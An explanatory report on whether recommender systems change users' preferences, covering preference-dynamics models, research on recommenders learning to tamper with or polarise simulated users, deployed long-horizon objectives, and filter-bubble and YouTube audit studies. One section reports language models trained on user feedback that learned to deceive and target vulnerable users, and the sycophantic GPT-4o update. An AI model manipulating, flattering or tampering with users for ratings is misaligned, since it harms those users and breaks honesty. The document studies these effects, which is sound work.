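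The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, and it goes wrong because it treats what they do as what they want. The user's preferences stay the same throughout. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction partly for this reason, since formal models of addiction also let past consumption change the value of later consumption. Long sessions that people regret are therefore evidence of a bad feed, but they aren't evidence of a preference shift. (The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Someone who thinks that an evening of idle scrolling is a perfectly good evening might disagree.)

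### How experience might change a taste

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three effects from psychology into rules for simulated users. Below, π is a list of numbers for the user's tastes, x is a similar list for the item on the screen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of each step.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar:

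change in π = γ(x − π)

Ana followed the same rule in the illustrative model, with a in place of γ. Hundreds of studies have examined the effect, but many used meaningless material, such as Japanese characters shown to people who don't read Japanese. One experiment used pictures of invented products, which are closer to what people see in a feed. Each additional showing raised people's ratings of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise per showing was only 0.03 points.

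Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what turned out well, as when a hungry rat learns to press a button that releases food. Curmei and colleagues base their rule for it on surprise, the difference between how much the user likes an item and how much earlier items led her to expect to like it. A pleasant surprise moves her tastes towards the item and a disappointment moves them away, in both cases by more when the surprise is bigger. The original research was on behaviour, and Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume its findings extend to preferences.

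Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of feelings to return to a baseline:

change in π = γ(baseline − π)

This has the same form as the pull of friends, work and boredom in Ana's model. In one of the experiments that Curmei and colleagues cite, people's enjoyment of a song was 15 points lower on a 100-point scale after a minute than after ten seconds. In another, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points over three days. These people were tiring of a single song or sticker, but a taste for a whole genre may not fade in the same way over months.

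The three rules make different predictions. In the simulations, a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating draws users who follow the mere-exposure rule towards one item that it keeps repeating. Users who follow the conditioning rule go through cycles. Their liking for a repeated item grows until their expectations catch up. A slight disappointment then starts a decline into indifference, and eventually they take up something else. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such cycles in the psychological literature, so this rule may be wrong. Users who only adapt return to their baseline whatever the system shows them. The team didn't test any of the rules on data from a real platform.

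Another simulation tested a recommender that offers only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. It achieved higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard method by leading mere-exposure users, whose tastes shift toward what they are shown, around in circles. Someone's viewing history can therefore be varied because the system keeps changing what they want.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study biased assimilation, in which people move towards things they like and away from things they dislike. Their update rule is

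new π = π + η(π · x)x, rescaled to length 1

Both π and x are arrows of length 1. The product π · x is the user's affinity for the item, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The number η sets the size of the step.

Suppose Ana's affinity for feud clips is 0.5, η is 0.1 and the app keeps showing her the same kind of feud. Her affinity rises to 0.54 after one clip, 0.83 after ten and 0.97 after twenty. Another user who starts at −0.5 reaches −0.97 after the same twenty clips. Mere exposure predicts that the second user would come to like feuds more, so an experiment could compare the two theories by repeatedly showing people something they mildly dislike.

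If biased assimilation is correct, pleasing users is almost trivial. The system only has to find something a user likes slightly and keep recommending it, and the user will come to like it much more. An engineer who saw the system's predictions come true might conclude that it had learned a taste the user already had. Studying users is harder, because the platform can observe a preference only by recommending something, and in this model nearly every recommendation changes the preference. Ana's random test clips would also change her preferences, although 20 clips in 1,000 shouldn't change them much. Dean and Morgenstern work out conditions under which a platform could still recover a user's initial preferences from her reactions.

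The model leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern describe boredom as a negative feedback loop, because seeing too much of something makes people want less of it. They cite evidence that users tire quickly of very similar recommendations. If Ana gets bored before the twentieth feud, her affinity may never get near 0.97.

### When a displayed rating changes the answer

Laboratory experiments have shown that a recommender can change the ratings people give. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. The second ratings were highly consistent with the first when the screen showed no prediction, but when it showed a prediction one point above or below the original rating, the new ratings tended to move in that direction. Users could, however, detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

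The likely explanation is anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether anchoring also affects opinions of something people have just watched. They showed the same sitcom episode to 206 people who hadn't seen it before. Beforehand, they gave some participants a made-up prediction from a recommender system that they would rate it 1.5 stars out of 5, and others a made-up prediction of 4.5. The low group gave the episode an average of 2.78 stars, the high group gave it 3.48, and a comparison group that saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The gap between the high and low groups was about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium to large effect.

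When the researchers described the system as an early test version with tentative predictions, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, which could easily be chance. Participants apparently treated the number as information from a source they could trust or distrust.

In the second experiment, with 197 people, a working recommender predicted how much each person would like a programme, and the researchers raised or lowered the displayed prediction by 1.5 stars. Compared with the true prediction, ratings were on average 0.40 stars higher in the raised group and 0.12 stars lower in the lowered group. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers shifted the displayed predictions by several different amounts. Ratings moved by about 0.35 stars in the same direction for each star added or subtracted.

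An anchored rating isn't yet a lasting preference. In the sitcom experiment, some participants saw the prediction only after the episode had ended, and it moved their ratings about as much as it did for those who saw it earlier. It can't have changed how much they laughed, so it more likely affected them while they were deciding what rating to give.

The effect extends beyond ratings. The 2022 review by Adomavicius and colleagues describes experiments in which people named their own price for songs. Raising the displayed prediction by one star increased what they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first. But they could see the prediction when they named their prices, and the review notes that researchers have hardly studied whether such effects last a day, a week or a month. A test of lasting preference could ask participants about the sitcom a month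 later, with no prediction on the screen, or record which of them chose to watch another episode.

There is also a problem in applying these results to Ana's feed. The review reports no discernible effect on ratings when a list of recommendations appears without predicted scores, and short-video apps don't usually show any. (Like counts might do something similar, since other people's average ratings influenced participants about as much as personal predictions did, but that is a guess.)

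Even a temporary effect can distort what the recommender learns. Suppose a system predicts 4 stars for a programme that Ana would otherwise rate 3. If the prediction shifts her rating by as much as in the joke experiment, she gives it about 3.35. The system's error appears to shrink from 1 star to about 0.65, and the system then trains on a rating that its own prediction influenced. This is a data loop, because it would happen even if her preferences never changed.

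### A jazz listener and a distressed teenager

Marek had never paid attention to jazz until his music app put a few tracks in a playlist. A year later, half of what he plays is jazz, he goes to a jazz club on Thursdays, and he is glad about the change. If he loved the first track, he discovered a taste he already had, but if he was indifferent to the first thirty and came to love jazz around the fortieth, his taste changed. That change was a preference shift if it wouldn't have happened without the app.

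A useful test of whether the app changed Marek's preferences is to compare how he responds to an unfamiliar jazz track now with how he would respond if the app had never recommended any jazz. If he responds more warmly because of the year of recommendations, Premise 1 is true of him, whether or not anyone should object to the change. One could argue that he always had the capacity to love jazz after forty tracks, so the app merely revealed it. But by that standard, nearly every acquired taste was there all along, and no experiment could ever find a preference shift.

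Lena is fifteen and watches clips about rare diseases, which frighten her. She finishes most of them, so the app sends more, and her viewing record looks much like Marek's. But she tells her sister that she hates the clips, and she has tapped "not interested" several times. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, her impulsive self is strongly drawn to the clips, but her reflective self wanted to stop long ago.

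The feed may still have changed Lena's behaviour. If she finishes more of a fixed set of test clips in June than in January, and more than similar teenagers with a different feed, the app has strengthened a habit. But if she still wants the clips to stop, Premise 1 is false of her, even though the feed is harming her. It would become true if she began to value the clips and, on reflection, wanted them to continue.

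## Whether the training objective rewards changing users

Ana could have developed her new taste for feuds without anyone at the company behind her app planning it. Training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score engineers chose, including behaviour that none of them intended. If changing users raises the score, training might produce a recommender that changes them.

The training objective may reward changing users because some people are easier to satisfy than others. Someone who finishes almost any feud video, for example, is easier to serve than someone whose interests vary from day to day. A long-horizon objective credits a recommendation with all the engagement that comes after it, so if a recommendation makes someone easier to satisfy, it gets credit for that change and training makes it more frequent. This can happen without the software having a concept of taste or a plan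 to alter anyone's, as long as certain clips in the data tend to come before better sessions.

### Two evenings with the same app

Suppose Ana opens the app on Monday and Tuesday and sees one clip each time. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a cooking clip and a 30% chance of clicking on a feud clip. But if she sees a feud clip on Monday, her chance of clicking on another one on Tuesday rises to 80%.

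| Monday's clip | Tuesday's best clip | Expected clicks, Monday | Expected clicks, Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feud | Feud | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Under a myopic objective, the app shows cooking on Monday because 0.5 is more than 0.3. It shows the feud if the objective is long-horizon and counts both evenings equally. If a click on Tuesday counts γ times as much as a click on Monday, the app shows the feud when 0.3 + 0.8γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, when γ is above two-thirds.

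The same total can arise without any change in Ana. Suppose that two-fifths of people with her history click on every feud clip, the rest never do, and her response to Monday's clip reveals which group she is in. A feud clip on Monday then gets 0.4 clicks on average. On Tuesday the app shows another feud clip to those who clicked and a cooking clip to everyone else, for an average of 0.7 clicks. The total is again 1.1.

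A long-horizon objective rewards finding out what people like as well as changing it. An engineer who sees a recommender give up clicks now for more clicks later can't tell from that alone whether it is learning users' preferences or changing them.

### Russell's claim about clicks

The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the incentive argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He claimed that the way to maximise clicks is to change users to make them more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He wrote that social media algorithms were already changing users in this way.

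Maximising clicks creates an incentive to change users only if the system counts later clicks as well as the next one. A system that counts only the next click isn't rewarded for making Ana more predictable next month. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) therefore connects Russell's concern with recommenders that use reinforcement learning to optimise a whole series of recommendations.

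Extreme videos may also attract clicks immediately. If so, a myopic system would recommend them too, and a feed full of them would not show that the system had learned to change users. Predictable users are also not necessarily profitable. A user who ignores every video is perfectly predictable, which would raise the score of a system that engineers judge by the accuracy of its forecasts, but he would add nothing to the score of one they judge by clicks.

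### How a change in training can reveal an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies forecasting systems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's incoming data that the system's own behaviour causes. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. The user base may become more predictable because users' interests change, which is the preference loop, or because unpredictable users leave, which is the population loop. Such shifts aren't always bad. For example, a good collision warning makes drivers brake, which prevents the crash it predicted.

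Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. They call it hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A myopic recommender could perform much better by changing its users but never learn to do so, because its training doesn't connect today's recommendation with next week's clicks. They asked whether a different training procedure could reveal the incentive while the objective stayed the same.

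In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A truly myopic learner should defect, and under ordinary myopic training the learners almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. Learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner still updated using only the current round, but those that had been cooperating tended to have higher rewards when the procedure compared them, so cooperation spread.

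Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed the test even without any population, mostly cooperating in three of five runs with γ set to 0. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation in its data mostly came with the better rewards that follow cooperation. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing an article always raises a user's interest in its topic, and that people use the service more when the top article interests them more. Users therefore changed even under ordinary training. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, users' interests and the mix of users changed faster, and interests moved further overall.

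The extra shift appeared only when accuracy was above about 60%. Below that, population-based training produced less shift than ordinary training. A recommender might therefore pass a test for this problem while its accuracy is low and fail it once its accuracy improves. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the simulated environment so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well for the news recommender.

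### A recommender that polarises simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans model reinforcement learning recommenders with a causal diagram in which a recommendation affects a user's opinions, opinions affect later clicks, and clicks determine the reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if the algorithm can influence opinions in a way that increases its expected reward. An algorithm exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

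This standard is clear but hard to apply to a real platform, because nobody has a population of users whose tastes are unaffected by feeds.

In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Whenever users saw an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rose, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

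They trained a Q-learning recommender on five users with different political leanings. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, centrist articles.

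It is easy to see why this could pay. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user if nothing changed. If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring that user to the 75% limit, they would get about 0.8 clicks and the 22 left-wing articles after them would get 16.5. (The eight is an invented figure, and the sum ignores the time spent working out the user's politics.)

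A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learning algorithm kept settling on tampering when they retrained it, even though a safer policy was about as good. However, the comparison is imperfect because the crude recommender also polarised users somewhat by accident, since about three of its ten random choices would come from the opposing side.

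The result depends on the rule about opposing articles. If these articles had no effect on users, or made them more moderate, the strategy would waste a quarter of the session. The algorithm could also train on as many simulated users as it needed, and their opinions changed within 30 articles. On a real platform, the effect of one clip on someone's tastes months later would be hard to detect in very noisy data, whereas a better guess about what they already like improves results immediately.

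Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is highly simplified and contributes little to understanding how tampering would look on a real platform.

### How far ahead deployed systems look

YouTube was using reinforcement learning to recommend videos by 2019. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the system ran only part of the recommender, choosing from a catalogue of around a million videos based on a person's watch history. It learned from logs of what earlier systems had shown, correcting for how likely those systems were to show each video.

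Other companies later tried longer horizons. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video service that weighted likes, shares and viewing time by how they related to the time people later spent in the app. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports significant improvements in a live test on a recommender with about a billion users.

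Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily optimise over a long horizon, though. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the usual series of stages with one model that generates recommendations. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it handled a quarter of requests on the company's two main apps and raised time spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24%. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning in OneRec aligns the recommender with a ranking model and doesn't optimise long-term reward.

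Kuaishou's shopping service works in a similar way. *OneMall* describes a system that serves more than 400 million people a day and uses the ranking model's output as the reward. If the ranking model predicts only immediate responses, reinforcement learning on its scores is still myopic. In March 2025, Spotify deployed a system that learns by trial and error what mix of music, podcasts and other content to show. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) states that the system's reward focuses on short-term engagement.

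Conversely, a company can have a long-horizon objective without reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Pinterest that credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, giving later ones less weight. An ordinary prediction model estimates this total, and the ranking formula includes the estimate as one more term. Pinterest now uses such rewards in its home feed, search, related items and notifications. In one home-feed test, the number of weekly users rose by 0.1%.

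Pinterest also rewards engagement outside a person's established interests. If a user engages with an item unlike anything they usually look at, that example counts double in training. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%. This comes close to rewarding a change in what people are interested in, and the engineers did it on purpose. (It may only reward discovery.)

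*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a comparable idea at Spotify. One model predicts whether a person will briefly try an item, another predicts how strong a listening habit they will later form with it, and the ranking combines the two predictions. The researchers hypothesize that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction largely by helping such habits form. Here again, the objective's designers hoped that recommendations would have a lasting effect on users, though on their habits rather than their preferences.

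Netflix has been more cautious about reinforcement learning. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight in training to viewing that tends to precede return visits or wider exploration of the catalogue. Reinforcement learning did better still in early experiments, but the researchers left it for later because training was so expensive. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates the whole Netflix homepage. The researchers tested a version without reinforcement learning on live users and had not yet released the version with it.

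Even the long horizons in these papers are fairly short. In the music recommender that Matveev and colleagues trained on past listening data, γ is 0.9, so a track ten places later counts about a third as much as the next one, and nothing after the session counts. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest model that predicts whether people will return within a week to items they saved. Such objectives could reward a recommender for a taste that forms in one evening, but would give it almost no reward for one that takes a year.

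Companies choose between models using live tests, which is roughly equivalent to population-based training. Netflix also tunes its reward system this way, aiming to match long-term satisfaction. The selection is probably much weaker than it was in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because a company compares only a few models at a time. The tests are also short. Pinterest's test of return visits, with around 12 million people in each group, ran for two months.

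### Shifts that nobody rewarded

No one has publicly shown that a deployed recommender has learned to shift users' preferences, which is a serious objection to Russell's claim that algorithms had already done so. The companies' papers report effects on engagement, and more engagement could come from better predictions, discovery or changed tastes. But the lack of a demonstrated case is only moderate evidence that there are none, because companies seldom publish measurements of what users want, and outsiders can't retrain the systems to see which recommendations depend on changing people.

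But a recommender can change people without any incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. In the illustrative model of Ana's preferences, a feed with k = 2 amplifies a slight leaning, although it responds only to her current interest and isn't rewarded for what she will want next month.

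Netflix's homepage test shifted the balance between new and established titles, and between television and films, in ways that Wang and colleagues had not explicitly optimised for. They suspect that the new model personalised more precisely and exposed a mismatch with older parts of the system. These were changes in what users were shown, so they don't support Premise 1, but they illustrate how an objective can have effects that its designers didn't choose.

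Premise 1 therefore doesn't depend on the incentive argument. The incentive matters more for what happens as recommenders improve. If an objective rewards changing users, a system that gets better at predicting the distant future will also get better at finding the changes that are rewarded. Without that reward, the system's improvement isn't directed at changing anyone, although it could still speed up accidental drift, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. The distinction also affects the choice of remedy, because objectives that remove the incentive, such as those Carroll and colleagues propose, may not prevent accidental shifts.

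### Chat assistants that learn from ratings

A chat assistant can be part of the same loop. People rate its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company trains the next version on those ratings, and the new replies affect what people do and think. An assistant has more ways to influence someone than a recommender does, because it writes a new reply for each person instead of choosing from a catalogue.

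Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

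Such behaviour would be hard to notice in the average approval rating. Suppose the vulnerable 2% go from approving half of the replies to approving all of them, and nobody else's ratings change. Overall approval rises by one percentage point, which a company would probably see as a modest improvement. The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people are vulnerable. It is better evidence that a model will learn to identify such people during training if they exist.

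OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

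The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in live comparisons liked it, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that this persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. The live test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate reactions.

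The GPT-4o case supports the point that systems can change users without being rewarded for it more than it supports the incentive argument. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up immediately, so long-term rewards aren't needed to explain it, and OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's accounts also don't establish that anyone's preferences changed. An assistant that tells people what they want to hear has adapted to them, although it may well change the views of someone whose doubts or anger it encourages.

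OpenAI also said that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Rewarding later outcomes, such as whether people return the following month, might discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it would also reward making them dependent on the assistant. Asking people after a month whether the advice was good would be a better measure, but an assistant could still get a favourable answer by changing their idea of good advice.

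## Filter bubbles and rabbit holes: whether recommendations narrow over time

A feed can narrow without changing anyone's tastes. It can also change tastes by showing people something new, as Marek's music app did when it led him to jazz. Most research on real platforms is about exposure rather than tastes, because researchers can record what appears on a screen much more easily than they can find out what the viewer wants.

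Researchers often use three distinct terms as if they were interchangeable. A filter bubble is exposure that personalisation has narrowed relative to a stated baseline. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whether by their own choice or an algorithm's. A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that grows steadily more concentrated or more extreme.

Filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes can each occur without the others. If Ana's app shows her almost nothing but cooking from the first day, she is in a filter bubble. It isn't an echo chamber, because she sees no opinions to agree with, or a rabbit hole, because the feed isn't getting narrower. If she turns personalisation off and reads posts in chronological order from twelve friends who all vote the same way, she is in an echo chamber, even though no algorithm chose the posts. If an autoplay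 queue shows every user the same forty videos, starting with a simple loaf and ending with grinding flour by hand, that is a rabbit hole, even though it isn't personalised and doesn't involve anyone's views.

The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" around 2010 and popularised it in a 2011 book of that name. He described companies working out who people are, showing them content to match, and then adjusting the match. He predicted that people would see less of what challenged them, often without realising it, and that society would fragment. In his best-known test, two friends searched Google for "Egypt" around the time of the 2011 revolution, and news of the revolution appeared on only one friend's first page of results. The journalist Jacob Weisberg then asked five people to run politically loaded searches and found only minor differences, but both tests were too small to settle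 much.

Pariser made a claim about what people are exposed to and predicted how that exposure would affect them. Studies of feeds can test only the claim about exposure, and their results depend heavily on how researchers measure exposure.

### Narrow by which measure?

Suppose Ana and another user, Ben, each see 100 clips in January and 100 in June:

| Topic | Ana, January | Ana, June | Ben, January | Ben, June |
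|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 85 | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Feuds | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Gardening | 5 | 30 | 85 | 40 |
| Music | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The number of topics in Ana's feed has fallen from four to three, so a researcher who counts topics would conclude that it has narrowed. Another common measure is entropy, which also takes account of how evenly the topics share the feed:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

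Each p is one topic's share of the feed. Entropy is 0 when a single topic fills the feed and highest when all topics get equal shares. The entropy of Ana's feed rises from 0.85 to 1.57, so by this measure the feed has become much broader.

A third researcher might measure how much users' feeds differ, for example as the share of Ana's feed that would have to change to match Ben's. That share falls from 80% to 10%. This should reassure anyone who fears that people are drifting into separate worlds, but not those who fear that everybody will end up watching the same things.

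Results also depend on how items are categorized. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which filter bubbles looked stronger when researchers sorted items into finer categories. *What is media diversity and do recommender systems have it* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) notes that most commercial recommenders deliberately diversify their lists. A feed may therefore do well on the kind of variety its engineers chose to protect and badly on another.

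### Compared with what?

Ana's June feed has an entropy of 1.57. A chronological feed of posts from the ten accounts she follows, nine about cooking and one about gardening, would have an entropy of about 0.47. A random feed drawn equally from the four topics would have an entropy of 2. Suppose that, choosing on her own from the whole catalogue, she would pick 60 cooking clips, 20 about feuds and 20 about gardening, which has an entropy of 1.37. Her June feed is then narrower than the random feed, but broader than both the chronological feed and her own choices.

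Almost any useful recommender will show a narrower range of items than a random feed, so comparing the two reveals little. Comparing recommendations with what users would choose on their own is more informative, but those choices are hard to observe because users made most of their recorded choices from earlier feeds.

Even when compared with users' past behaviour, recommendations in real data can be either narrower or broader. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, sorted the users and items in Gowalla, a dataset of places people visited, into communities with many links within them and few between them. On average, 78% of the items in a user's history came from the user's own community, compared with 90% of the top 20 recommendations. For users with the most wide-ranging histories, however, this share was about five percentage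 points lower in their recommendations than in their histories.

A feed that exaggerates any leaning it detects would produce this pattern. In the illustrative model of Ana's preferences, moving from 78% to 90% requires a k of about 1.7. However, the recommendations came from models run on stored data, and nobody received them.

*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports the opposite for films with content warnings. It adds warnings, such as one for blood and gore, to ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by University of Minnesota researchers. A personalised model recommended fewer films with warnings than users' own histories contained, while a list of popular films contained the most. Replacing the personalised recommendations with the popular list would therefore have exposed these users to more films with warnings.

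### What people do with recommendations

An early test of Pariser's idea also used MovieLens. Nguyen (2014) compared users who followed the site's recommendations with users who ignored them. The researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings and the three months after those, partly because newcomers often rate films they saw long before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used detailed content tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. Users counted as followers if they had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and as ignorers if they had taken them in none.

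The range of films recommended and the range people rated both narrowed over time, but they narrowed less for people who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them. Nguyen suggests that narrowing happens naturally as people develop preferences, and that a recommender can slow it. Researchers who studied only the followers might have blamed the recommender for the narrowing, even though it was steeper among people who never took its advice. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, shoppers' choices also narrowed when they accepted no recommendations.

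The result doesn't prove that recommendations broaden people's viewing, because users sorted themselves into the two groups. People who take suggestions may be more adventurous to begin with. Ratings are also an imperfect record of viewing, and MovieLens doesn't play the next film automatically.

In a simulation, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar's *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* reproduced the MovieLens pattern, in which recommendations slowed the narrowing of each user's choices. The recommendations also made users more alike. The newest MovieLens experiment, *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), tested interfaces that help people explore more widely, but did not measure whether the recommender caused their narrow habits.

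In 2020, Holtz and colleagues reported an experiment that randomly assigned Spotify users to receive either personalised podcast recommendations or popular podcasts. Random assignment meant that the results could not be explained by who chooses to follow recommendations. Personalisation made each listener's podcasts less varied and made listeners differ more from one another, as Pariser feared. Aridor and colleagues had found the reverse of both effects in their simulation. The different baselines may explain much of the disagreement. The Spotify experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular podcasts, which already make listeners alike, whereas the simulation compared recommendations with none.

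On Facebook, researchers working with the company gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users saw more from sources with politically mixed audiences than people who kept the usual feed, so the algorithm had narrowed exposure by that measure. They also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. (Whether this altered anyone's opinions is a separate matter.)

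### Following YouTube's recommendations

By the late 2010s, the best-known worry about recommenders was that YouTube led people from ordinary politics to extremism. Researchers who had automated accounts, or bots, blindly follow its recommendations found that these led to ideologically biased videos. Researchers who studied people's browsing records found that viewing of radical videos did not, on average, increase over months or over a long session. Neither method could show what the same people would have watched without the recommendations.

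In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023; journal version 2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined the two approaches. They started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, and found 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. From these they drew 24,871 viewing histories, each 120 videos long. About 66% of the histories came from a group that watched almost exclusively centrist news, and only 1.12% from a group that watched mostly far-right news. The researchers chose 125 histories to replay, 32 centrist and 93 far-right, to have enough heavy viewers to study.

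For each history, four bots logged in and watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One bot then watched the 60 videos the real person had watched next. Of the other three, one always took the top sidebar recommendation, one picked at random from the first 30 sidebar recommendations, and one picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations generally watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. For centrists, the difference was small. When the bot followed the top recommendation, the gap grew by roughly 0.003 points for each far-right video among the first 60. The standard deviation of the partisanship scores was 0.08, so 20 more far-right videos among those 60 would widen the gap by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

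Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them later. The burst is more likely a sign that the person's interests had already changed than the cause of YouTube recommending more of the same and drawing them further in. After bursts of three or four videos, real people went on to watch more partisan material than bots that followed the recommendations.

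In another experiment, bots that had imitated far-right viewers switched to watching videos from a centrist's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of these. On the homepage, a small share remained after 90, and partisan recommendations faded more slowly for bots that had watched 120 far-right videos than for bots that had watched 30.

This is strong evidence against a general rabbit hole towards the far right in YouTube's desktop recommendations in early 2023, when the experiments ran. It is weaker evidence about what people would watch if YouTube had no recommender. The real viewers had chosen their videos with recommendations on the screen, and years of earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes. The gap between the person and the bot, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the user's "preference", could therefore be partly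 a product of the recommender.

The experiment also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, left out phones, and gave every video from a channel the same partisanship score. Nor can it show that the algorithm that caused the original alarm was harmless. YouTube changed that algorithm in 2019, and nobody outside the company can rebuild the older version to test it. YouTube said the changes had cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%.

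Research on YouTube's short videos suggests a different kind of narrowing. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) cites a large audit that began with videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election. The recommendations quickly moved towards entertainment and other non-political topics. A user trying to follow the election would probably say the feed had narrowed, though one who wanted distraction might call the change variety.

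### Why automated accounts find more narrowing

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) tried to explain why studies using bots found that recommendations led towards extreme videos, while studies of people found that recommendations weren't the main route to them. They simulated 600 users, 600 items and a recommender that suggests what similar users have consumed. The items covered five political positions, and those at either end appealed strongly to only a few users.

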